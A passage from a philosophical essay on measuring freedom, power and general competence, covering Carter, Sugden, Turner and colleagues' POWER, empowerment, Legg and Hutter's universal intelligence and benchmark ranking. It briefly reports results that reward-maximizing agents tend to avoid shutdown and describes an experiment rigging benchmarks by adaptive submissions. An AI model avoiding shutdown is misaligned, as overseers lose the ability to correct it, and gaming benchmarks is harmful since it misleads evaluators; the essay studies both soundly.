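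But this depends on the facts about Albania, and Taylor could choose another case. Suppose one country bans only private cars and another bans only silent prayer. Driving involves far more physical movement than silent prayer, which involves almost none, so on a physical measure the ban on prayer hardly reduces anyone's freedom. Yet many believers would rather give up their cars than silent prayer.

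Carter's main reply is that a measure weighted by significance shows how much good people's freedoms do in terms of other values, such as religion or health, rather than how much freedom people have. He says both are worth knowing, but if we report only the weighted figure, we can't see the amount of freedom. Garnett makes the same point with bags of apples, where having better apples doesn't mean having more of them.

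The reply is convincing about the word "more". In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) likewise holds that the quality of a person's options does not affect how much freedom they give her. He adds that these disputes are conceptual, since philosophers who disagree about how to measure freedom disagree about what it is to be freer than someone else. Economists who disagree about how to measure inflation at least agree that they are trying to measure how much prices rise.

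Carter's argument, though, leaves a gap between the amount of freedom and its non-specific value. Cote thinks the quality of the options affects this value, which seems right if we value freedom partly as insurance against a change of plan. Permission to hop home on one leg protects hardly anyone against such a change, and a thousand permissions of this kind offer hardly more protection than one. So someone can agree that freedom is valuable for unknown ends and still deny that this value grows with freedom's physical extent.

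Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), combines the two approaches. He multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by factors that reflect their importance. If driving counts for 10 units and worship for 2, any factor above 5 for worship makes it count for more than driving. To avoid Carter's complaint, Kramer allows only factors based on values that freedom serves in general. Carter replies that such a factor still reflects the value of being free to do one particular thing.

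Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, defends the mixed approach. He argues that the value of particular freedoms is a constituent of freedom's non-specific value, as hydrogen is a constituent of water, so a measure that includes the value of particular freedoms may still measure freedom's non-specific value. He also argues that evaluation enters into measures of ordinary things. People measure food in calories rather than by how full it makes them, probably because people in rich countries worry more about obesity than about hunger. This example isn't enough to support Kramer, whose factors go into the calculation itself. It shows that people's concerns decide which property of food they measure, which Carter can accept, but the number of calories in a potato doesn't depend on anyone's concerns.

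They also bring in the disagreements that a neutral measure was supposed to avoid. The philosopher Will Kymlicka retold Taylor's example, counting the right to vote among London's freedoms. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, a libertarian essay, replies that voting is an attempt to oppress others, not a freedom. Kymlicka and the essayist would be unlikely to agree on a factor for voting.

### One option or two

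Anyone who counts options has to decide what makes two options separate. Suppose one village has a blue car, a red car and a green car for hire, and another has a train and a ferry. The first village has more vehicles, by three to two, but the second has more kinds of transport, by two to one. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* states that neutral measures face a difficulty because more diverse options seem to offer more freedom, but diversity depends on significant differences, and "significant" is an evaluative word.

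Carter hoped that physical measurement would account for diversity by itself. In his example, the first brand of washing powder in a shop enables a customer to wash her clothes. A second brand that does exactly the same job adds only the possibility of taking a different box off the shelf, so twenty-one brands needn't give her three times the freedom of seven. But Kramer noticed that Carter's own formula doesn't give this result. It adds up combinations, including washing clothes with one brand and washing them with the other, so it counts the washing twice. Carter conceded the point and said he would like to think that "what is at fault here is my proposed formula".

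A better formula would still not solve the problem. Garnett imagines one restaurant with fifty wines of different varieties and another with fifty merlots, all of the same strength and price. A drinker could change the physical world to much the same extent in either restaurant. The first list is obviously more diverse, but that is because of how the wines taste and because people care about taste.

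Physics doesn't settle the unit of measurement either. One treadmill offers any speed from 0 to 10 km/h, and another any speed from 10 to 18. Both offer infinitely many speeds, so we have to measure the range instead of counting. In speed, the first treadmill has the wider range, by 10 to 8. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so in energy the second has the wider range, by 224 to 100. The two quantities rank the treadmills in opposite orders, even though both are physical and neither is defined in evaluative terms.

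### Sugden's argument from originality

Robert Sugden first proposed, in *Measuring Opportunity*, to measure how far people can satisfy preferences in general, rather than the ones they happen to have. He later argued, in *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), that no measure can do what liberals want from it. Every measure divides the possible options in some way, and unless the division is arbitrary, it rests on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably choose. All measures of opportunity are therefore biased against people who will want something nobody has thought of. Before skateboarders discovered what they could do in drained swimming pools, for example, one of these pools would have added almost nothing to a list of things for teenagers to do.

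Sugden accepts that Carter's measure is coherent, but asks why the movement of objects should matter more than the changes that would interest a biologist or an artist. Carter replies that a value-free measure can have an ethical justification, but Garnett thinks this may miss Sugden's point. Sugden objects that liberals' ethical reasons for measuring opportunity, which include room for originality, require a measure that is neutral between all conceivable ways of living, and that no such measure exists.

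Garnett replies that people who value room for individuality value something fairly definite, and can use their reasons for valuing it to choose between rival measures. If the physical measure serves those reasons best, they should use it. This answers the claim that measurement is impossible, but it doesn't remove the bias. Garnett says only that a counting component can be "partially sufficient for neutrality".

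In *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, Sugden (2010) gave up listing people's options and suggested comparing their real incomes to judge fair distribution. But real income is income adjusted for prices, and people who want different things need different adjustments.

### Garnett's defence of counting

Garnett accepts most of the case against counting options. If you think the blue car is the best way to travel, having a train as an alternative is better insurance against being wrong than having a red car. A fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke is hardly better than one with fifty. A state that permits only heterosexual marriage doesn't become more liberal by offering marriage licences in more fonts. In each case, the reasons for valuing freedom non-specifically seem to be reasons for valuing variety.

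Garnett nevertheless keeps the number of options as a separate factor, because judgments of variety depend on human interests. Most people think that a choice between being a poet and a baseball pitcher offers more variety than a choice between two baseball positions, pitcher and shortstop. Someone who sorted careers by first letter would disagree, since "poet" and "pitcher" both start with "p". We don't sort careers that way because first letters rarely matter to us. But if we may be mistaken about what is valuable, we may also be mistaken about which differences matter. Garnett therefore measures a person's position with respect to liberty by the value, variety and number of her options. The number should get more weight the less we trust our judgments about value and variety.

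This is a reason to count options. A list of fifty merlots looks monotonous to most drinkers, but someone may later come to care about vineyards, and the list will turn out to have been more varied than it seemed. The fridge example suggests that this possibility deserves very little weight, and Garnett describes quantity as perhaps a relatively small part of the whole. The weight also depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which he says only philosophical argument can settle. Two people could therefore agree on the value, variety and number of everyone's options and still disagree about who has more freedom of choice.

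Garnett also needs a way to count options. If their number depends on the same classification as their variety, counting gives no protection against a mistake in that classification. Carter's physical units avoid this problem because they ignore what people want, but they have the weakness shown by the example of silent prayer. Garnett shows that someone who wants a neutral measure has reason to include a count. He claims only that the resulting ranking is more neutral than one without a count, and he doesn't show that it is neutral.

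### What a ranking of opportunities assumes

*Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) derives both counting and Sen's approach from a single method. The method starts with a choice of which preference orderings to consider. Set A matches set B if, on every one of these orderings, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. The score of A is the number of different options that appear in at least one of the sets A matches.

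If we allow only one ordering, we rank sets by their best option, as we would for the steak lover. If we allow every ordering, A matches B only when it contains everything in B, because for any option A lacks, some ordering ranks that option first. A's score is then the number of options it contains, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

Suppose the only options are a blue car, a red car and a train. If we admit every ordering, the set of both cars and the set of the blue car and the train each score 2. If we admit only orderings that treat the two cars as equally good, the blue car alone scores 2, because it is as good as the red car. Adding the red car leaves the score at 2, while adding the train instead raises it to 3. Most people wanted this result, but we got it by deciding that colour doesn't matter, and a collector of red cars could reasonably disagree.

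A set of options never scores lower than a set it contains, whichever preference orderings we include. When neither set contains the other, their ranking can depend on which orderings we include. Including all of them avoids favoring some people's goals over others', but it also means that adding a second car counts for no less than adding a train.

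## Averaging success over possible goals

Foster's method compares sets of options by the best option in each, but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Another approach is to score how well someone can achieve each of many goals, then average the scores. Some AI researchers use this to measure the power of a position, assuming that whoever occupies it makes the best possible choices. Others use it to measure the competence of an agent (a person or system that pursues goals) by its results in many different situations. Power doesn't imply competence, since a beginner at chess can have a winning position without noticing.

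### The power of a position

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step, the world is in one of finitely many states and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine how likely each next state is. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

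Let V*_R(s, γ) be the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s can expect if its goal is R. The power of the state is then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, since the discounts on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ).

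Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of several final outcomes and then stays there forever. The POWER of its present state is the average reward of the best outcome it can reach. If D draws each outcome's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one outcome has a POWER of 1/2. With n outcomes, the best reward is below x only if all n rewards are, which has probability x^n, so the average best reward is n/(n + 1). This gives 2/3 for two outcomes and 3/4 for three. With these rewards, POWER ranks such states by their number of outcomes.

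Suppose that the reward of the single outcome is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the other rewards stay the same. Its average is 0.75, so the state with one outcome has more POWER than the state with two, and as much as the state with three. We have changed only which goals we consider likely, so nobody in this world can do anything they couldn't do before. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the choice of D. If D rewards only a state that the agent can never leave, that state has the highest possible POWER, although an agent there has no choices.

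Their theorems therefore concern what holds for most reward functions, in a particular sense of "most". They take any distribution D with bounded rewards and consider every distribution produced by permuting the states, that is, by changing which state gets which rewards. In the example, the first state leads only to outcome A, and the second leads to B or C. If A has the higher range of rewards, the first state has the higher average reward, 0.75 to 0.67. If B or C has it instead, the second state has the higher average, 0.79 to 0.5, so the second state does better in two of the three cases.

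More generally, if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state wins at least as many of these comparisons as it loses, for every D and every discount rate. The proof matches each distribution that favours the state with fewer options to a permuted one that favours the other state, as swapping A and B does here. Turner and colleagues use similar arguments to show that agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single final state and staying on usually leaves several others within reach.

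These theorems don't require choosing a distribution, but they treat all permutations as equal. Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. B and C are useless to a town where everyone wants only A, even though they win most of the comparisons. The theorems also don't apply to two states when neither has a copy of the other's options.

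Moving to the state with more POWER can be a mistake for most goals, because POWER measures how well the agent can do on average, not how often a move is best. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3. The second is the better choice with probability 2/3, because the first gives access to an additional outcome but is a detour on the way to the others.

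### Empowerment

Another measure of position does without rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name empowerment. They treat the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and the later states as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel,

max I(a; s′),

where I(a; s′) is the mutual information between the action a and the later state s′, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach. In bits, it is 0 for one outcome, 1 for two and about 1.58 for three. If every action leads to the same coin toss, empowerment is also 0, because the agent has no influence on which of the two states occurs.

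Changing the reward of outcome A doesn't affect these numbers. But empowerment, like a count of options, depends on how we distinguish outcomes. A choice between a red car and a blue one is worth one bit if we treat them as different and zero if we don't. A choice between life and death is also worth one bit, the same as a choice between two hats.

Turner and colleagues raise the more technical objection that someone has to decide how many steps ahead to look. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the number grows. Looking at one moment at a time can also miss control over a sequence. Suppose one traveller chooses between two towns for Monday and, separately, between two for Tuesday, while another chooses between two fixed two-day itineraries that differ on both days. Each has one bit of empowerment over where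 she is on each day, but the first can choose among four trips and the second between only two.

### Power that a person can use

POWER assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, which can make it unrealistic. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but we wouldn't say that the buyer has the power to win. They suggest replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. If an agent could reach five final outcomes but acts at random, its average reward is 1/2. The average rises to 3/4 when the agent knows how to reach three of the outcomes, and to 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

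Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also take people's limits into account. They want an AI system to increase people's power without having to guess what anyone wants. Their measure has three steps. They first define a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach, so that success is simply the probability of reaching one of them. They then adjust this probability for the person's limited rationality. In their model, people act partly from habit and social norms, and partly by choosing actions that look better to them more often than actions that look worse. People also have fixed expectations about how others will behave, and plan for the worst action that the AI system has not ruled out by a commitment. Finally, Heitzig and Potham combine the results for all goals:

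W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where V(g) is the person's probability of achieving goal g and the sum is over all the goals in the model.

For someone who makes no mistakes and can choose among one, two or three certain outcomes, each of which is a goal, W is 0, 1 or 1.58 bits, the same as empowerment. For someone who makes mistakes, having more options can reduce her power. If ζ is 2 and her rationality parameter, which sets how reliably she picks the better action, is also 2, her power is greatest with about six options, at about 1.1 bits. With twenty options, she picks the wrong one so often that her power falls to about 0.65 bits, whereas a perfectly rational person would have 4.3.

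The exponent ζ determines how much certainty matters. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, and each of the four possible results is a goal. She can achieve any one of them with probability one half. If ζ is 1, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit, as if she were choosing between two certain outcomes. If ζ is 2, the sum is 1 and her power is 0, as if she had no choice. Heitzig and Potham prefer values above 1 because they want the AI system to reduce uncertainty.

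In a small experiment, the researchers placed a simulated robot and a simulated human in a grid, with a locked door between the human and some of the cells. The robot didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way. So an AI system can help with a goal that it doesn't know, at least when the same action helps with many goals. But the researchers had made every open cell a possible goal and given each one the same weight in the sum. If the human had wanted the door to stay locked, opening it would still have counted as an increase in her power.

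### Universal intelligence

These measures keep the world fixed and vary the goals, but to measure an agent's competence, we also have to see how it does in different worlds. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), informally defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it includes both a goal and a world. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one.

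Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum is over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts as much as 1,024 environments that take 20 bits each.

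The weights can't all be equal because, as Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, no uniform probability distribution exists on the integers. If infinitely many environments each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, they would add up to zero.

Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that apply the principle, on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by the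 quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure gives some plausible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better, because it can learn a little in many environments.

However, simplicity is a strange way to weight goals. The program for an environment has to describe its rewards, so goals that take shorter programs to describe count for more. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". A program for this is very short, whereas one that rewards the agent for comforting a grieving child would be enormous, so the formula gives far more weight to alternating. Occam's razor is a principle about which hypotheses to believe,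 and gives no reason to think that simple goals matter more than complicated ones.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it. Theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. But there are infinitely many such machines, and a task that needs only a short program on one may need a long program on another, much as it may take one line in one programming language and a page in another.

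Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can matter. They imagine an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divide the rest among all the others. Every agent that starts with the first action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the second scores below 0.001, regardless of what else they can do.

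By similar constructions, Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score on the machine for which it is designed, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". "Relative" seems a better word, since the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once we have chosen a machine.

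The usual defence is the invariance theorem. One universal machine can simulate another by running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of that program. If the program is c bits long, no weight falls by more than a factor of 2^c.

For prediction, this is often good enough. A method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by favouring simple explanations makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a computer can generate, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and matters less if we first give the method everything we already know. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the limit on errors, though finite, can be arbitrarily large for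 a particular sequence.

A constant that becomes negligible in the long run can still determine which of two agents scores higher. Suppose A and B do equally well in every environment except a maze and a card game. A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and B earns the reverse. On one machine, the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game takes 12, so the maze has four times the weight and A scores higher. On another, the maze takes 13 bits and the card game 11, so B scores higher. Neither description changes by more than three bits, and the invariance theorem allows much larger changes.

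Unlike predictors, agents may also never correct a bad starting assumption. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so evidence gradually corrects the assumption. An agent that starts out convinced that hell lies behind a door may never open the door and find out that it was wrong. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

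Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the machine can change the ranking. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude machines that give 99.9% of the weight to a choice between heaven and hell, even though nobody would seriously propose one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. We would have to choose a standard machine if we required a short translation to and from it, and this rule would still allow some bad machines. One machine that Leike and Hutter construct makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy unless its expected reward falls to a low threshold. If the threshold is 0.001,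 this machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

Building a practical test requires further choices. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, so any actual test has to approximate it. Schaul and colleagues suggest testing agents only on games, partly because games interest many people, but acknowledge that restricting the environments introduces a bias.

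### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that needs no rewards, only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. We find the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and take the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

If an agent achieves the best of 1,024 possible outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and the agent's optimization power is 10 bits. If it achieves the 256th best, the share is 1/4 and its optimization power is 2 bits.

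The score depends on how outcomes are ranked. If we reverse the ranking, the best outcome becomes the worst, every outcome is at least as good as it, and achieving it is worth 0 bits. Yudkowsky uses the agent's own preferences as the ranking, as Hobbes did when he defined power by what seems good to the man who has it. A burglar and a doctor can then get the same score for achieving outcomes that rank equally high in their own preferences.

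But we have to learn an agent's preferences from something other than the outcome we are scoring. Otherwise we could say that a rock wanted to lie exactly where it is and credit it with enormous optimization power. The number of bits also depends on how we count outcomes, as empowerment does. And an agent may be excellent at getting what it wants but useless for anything we want, so a high score for its own preferences doesn't show that it has a general resource others could use.

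### No free lunch

Could we avoid favouring any goals by treating all possible problems alike? David Wolpert and William Macready answered a version of this question in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Their theorem is about search. There is a finite set of points, each of which has one of a finite number of values, and a search method checks points one at a time without checking any of them twice. Let f be an assignment of values to points. For any two methods a and b, any number of checks m and any sequence of m values d,

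Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sums are over every possible f. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for all methods, if every f has the same weight.

Suppose there are three plots of land in a row, and each either has oil or doesn't, which makes eight possible maps. Two prospectors can each drill two plots. Ana drills the first and third, and Ben drills the first and second. Each finds oil at least once on six of the eight maps and twice on two. Neither would do better on average by using the result from the first plot to decide where to drill next, because whatever that result is, each remaining plot has oil on exactly half of the maps that are still possible.

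This suggests an argument against any neutral measure of general competence:

1. A single score for general competence is a weighted average of success over problems.
2. The weights are either equal for all possible problems or unequal.
3. If they are equal, every agent gets the same score.
4. If they are unequal, someone has chosen to count some problems more than others.
5. To count some problems more than others is to favour the ends that those problems serve.

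It follows that no such score can both distinguish between agents and be neutral between ends.

We could reject the first premise and call one agent more competent than another only if it does at least as well on every problem and better on some. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this standard if we include all the environments that a computer can simulate. Whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, a different environment rewards exactly what the second agent does and punishes anything else.

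The third premise goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which is about search over finitely many points. Infinitely many environments can't all be given equal weight, as we saw. But Leike and Hutter have a similar result for agents with a finite lifetime. They construct a machine on which each program begins with a random string that scrambles the agent's actions, so all agents get the same score.

### Weights that describe the world

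The fifth premise is the weakest. Nearly all the assignments in the no-free-lunch theorem look like random noise, and the world doesn't. Someone who gives more weight to problems with the kind of regularity we find in the world may be describing it without expressing any values.

Suppose geologists discover that the middle plot always matches at least one of its neighbours. This rules out two of the eight maps, the one with oil only in the middle and the one with oil everywhere except the middle. If the remaining six are equally likely, Ana has a 5/6 chance of finding oil at least once, and Ben has a 4/6 chance. For a client who needs one working well, Ana is now the better prospector, and this conclusion depends on geology rather than on anyone's values.

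Other clients may need two working wells to pay for a pipeline. Ana finds oil in both of her plots on one of the six maps, and Ben does on two, so these clients should hire Ben, even though the facts about the oil are the same as before. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, Ana has the higher average when w is more than one half, Ben has the higher average when it is less, and they tie when it is exactly one half.

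The reply therefore works for half of what an environment contains. We can use facts to work out which maps are likely, but not to decide how much each client's goal should count. The formula for POWER keeps the two separate, with the probabilities of moving from one state to another describing the world and the distribution D describing goals.

We could also weight goals by how common they are, which is also a factual matter. Suppose thirty clients want one well and ten want two, but the ten who want two each pay four times as much. If we count clients, the first goal gets three quarters of the weight and Ana wins, but if we count money, the second gets four sevenths and Ben wins. Both measures are value-free in Carter's sense, but they give more weight to different goals, and the market data don't determine which one we should use.

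A third prospector, Cleo, asks her clients what they need. She drills the first and third plots for those who want one well, and the first and second for those who want two. She matches Ana on the first goal and does better on the second, and she matches Ben on the second goal and does better on the first. We can rank Cleo above both of them without deciding how much each goal counts, but we can't rank Ana and Ben that way.

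## From agreement on every task to a single ranking

Cleo dominates Ana and Ben, meaning she never does worse than either and sometimes does better. Among the three AI systems in the earlier example, B dominates C, because B scored 60 on each of coding, medical advice and translation, while C scored 55, 48 and 50. Dominance doesn't rank A, which scored 90, 50 and 45, against either system, because A beats both on coding and loses to both on translation.

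Mathematicians call a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked a partial order. Dominance needs no weights, and it doesn't require a point in coding to mean the same as a point in translation, because it uses only the order of the systems on each task. But it ranks few pairs. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each task, and their results on different tasks were independent, one would dominate the other with probability 1/4 for three tasks and 1/256 for nine. Real test scores are correlated, so dominance is more common than that. Adding tasks makes each remaining case of dominance more informative but tends to leave fewer cases, because a new task can't rank a previously unranked pair unless the two systems were tied on every earlier task.

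### Sen's partial rankings

Amartya Sen argued that we can often rank more pairs than dominance alone allows, without agreeing on exact weights. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he used the example of Nero, who supposedly played music while Rome burned. Nobody knows how much of a Roman's suffering equals a given amount of Nero's enjoyment. But at any exchange rate a sensible person might propose, the Romans lost more than Nero gained, so we can call the fire bad overall without choosing a rate. The method is to collect all the weightings people could reasonably defend, and rank x above y only if x ranks higher under every one.

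If we count every weighting as defensible, the ranking reduces to dominance. Suppose instead everyone agrees that coding deserves at least a fifth of the weight. C can outscore A only if coding has less than an eighth, so A now ranks above C. A and B remain unranked, because B is ahead whenever coding has less than a quarter of the weight and A whenever it has more than a third. If everyone agreed on at least 40% for coding, the ranking would be complete, with A first, B second and C third.

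Narrowing the range of weights lets us rank more pairs, but requires a stronger value judgment. An index with fixed weights is the extreme case. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gave two reasons for not going that far. People may not yet have worked out which weights they accept, or their values may not determine exact weights. In the second case, a complete ranking of A and B is more precise than anyone's values justify.

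### Better for every end

In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever her goals, available actions and prior beliefs. This is true exactly when someone could produce the second source's reports by adding noise to the first's.

Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%, on wet and dry days alike. Someone with the better forecast can reverse one in eight of its reports at random. The altered forecast is right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, which makes it equivalent to the worse one. A farmer or a burglar can therefore use the better forecast to carry out any plan they could base on the worse one. By the theorem, if adding noise to one source can't reproduce a second, some decision-maker does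 better with the second.

For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease. Test X gives the right result for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. Test Z detects every sick patient but also gives a positive result for half of the healthy ones. Overall, X is right for 90% of patients and Z for 75%. But adding noise to either test's results cannot make it match the other. X would catch every sick patient only if it called everyone sick, and Z would reduce its false alarms to 10% of healthy patients only if it missed at least 80% of the sick. So neither test is better for everyone. The clinic should use Z if missing a case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and X if it is less.

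Blackwell's condition is closer to a value-neutral comparison than anything we have seen so far, because it requires us to say which facts the reports are about, but not which goals are likely or important.

An analogous condition for AI systems would be that the owner of one system can reproduce another system's output on any input by degrading her own system's output. The degrading must add no ability, because otherwise she could discard her own system's answer and ask the other system. It must also take almost no effort, like reversing a forecast. An expensive system can't replace a cheap one for someone with a lot of easy work, even if it can imitate the cheap one perfectly. A system that refuses a request also can't replace one that complies, although refusing doesn't show a lack of capability.

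Leike and Hutter's result that no agent is best in every computable environment doesn't rule this out. Their argument uses an environment that rewards exactly what the other agent does, and a user who knew this could tell her system to do what that agent does.

Test scores are weak evidence that the condition holds. Suppose each translation mark is the number of sentences a system got right out of the same 100. B got 60 right and C got 50, but they may have only ten correct sentences in common. C would then succeed on 40 sentences that B gets wrong, and no amount of noise would correct B's translations of them. A customer who needs one of those 40 sentences should choose C, even though B dominates C on the three scores.

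Dominance on the tested tasks also doesn't guarantee dominance on untested ones, as the chess club found when it needed C. To extend the result, we have to assume that the untested tasks depend on the same abilities. The result may not hold even on new questions from the tested tasks if developers have been adjusting their systems to the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies this problem for benchmarks with several criteria. In one example, three systems have error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks. None dominates another, and each comes first under some weighting. A developer therefore has more ways to produce a winner than on a benchmark with a single total score, and each win reveals something about the particular test questions.

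Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks to show how far this can go. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random. They could see the scores of programs that no earlier submission dominated, and they used these scores to combine the programs by majority vote. In an average of 95% of trials, the final program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions from the same tasks. When they could see only total scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. Because these were deliberate attacks, Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

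### Tasks as voters

A firm choosing one system to buy, or anyone publishing a leaderboard, needs to know whether A or B is better. If the tasks are weighted equally, A has the higher mean score, 61.7 to B's 60. We could instead rank the systems by majority, counting each task as one vote. B leads A on medical advice and translation, so it wins by two votes to one. A beats C by two votes to one, and B beats C by three to zero, so the majority ranking is B, A, C.

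The methods disagree because the mean reflects A's 30-point lead on coding, while the vote reflects only that A leads. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a method ordinal if it uses only the ranking on each task, and cardinal otherwise. With an ordinal method, we don't have to decide how many points of translation a point of coding is worth, the kind of decision that made Rawls's index of primary goods hard to construct.

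Unfortunately, ordinal methods have a problem of their own. Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No ordinal method can satisfy all of the following:

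- Universality: the method gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever order the models have on each task.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that is ahead of another on every task is ahead of it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, not on any other model.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task decides the overall order by itself, whatever the results on the other tasks.

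The reason is easy to see for three tasks if we also require the method to treat all tasks alike and all models alike. Independence then means that a two-to-one split must always go to the majority, always go to the minority, or always produce a tie. It can't always produce a tie, because A would then tie with both B and C, so B and C would have to tie with each other, even though B is ahead of C on every task.

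Now suppose three other models rank X, Y, Z on one task, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on the last. X leads Y on two tasks, Y leads Z on two, and Z leads X on two. If the model that leads on more tasks is placed higher, X is above Y, Y is above Z and Z is above X. If the model that leads on fewer tasks is placed higher, the cycle is reversed. Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. Arrow's theorem also covers methods that treat tasks or models differently, and shows that the other three conditions can hold together only if one task is a dictator.

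Many benchmarks violate independence. HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford University, ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. B wins five of its six comparisons with A and C, and A wins three of its six with B and C. Suppose we add three weak systems that each score 70 on coding and 40 on the other two tasks. A beats them on all three tasks, but B beats them only on medical advice and translation. A now wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 11, so A moves ahead of B although neither system has changed.

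The mean doesn't have this problem, because a model's score doesn't depend on which other models we test. But it uses the size of each lead, so we must be able to compare leads on different tasks. Sen showed in his 1970 book that Arrow's result still holds when we know the strength of each voter's preferences, unless we can compare those strengths between voters.

The size of a system's lead on a benchmark depends on the test's design. Suppose testers replace half of the coding problems with questions that every system gets right half the time. A's coding mark falls to 70, B's to 55 and C's to 52.5. Their order on coding hasn't changed, but A's mean is now 55 and B's is 58.3, so B comes first overall.

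### Diversity and stability

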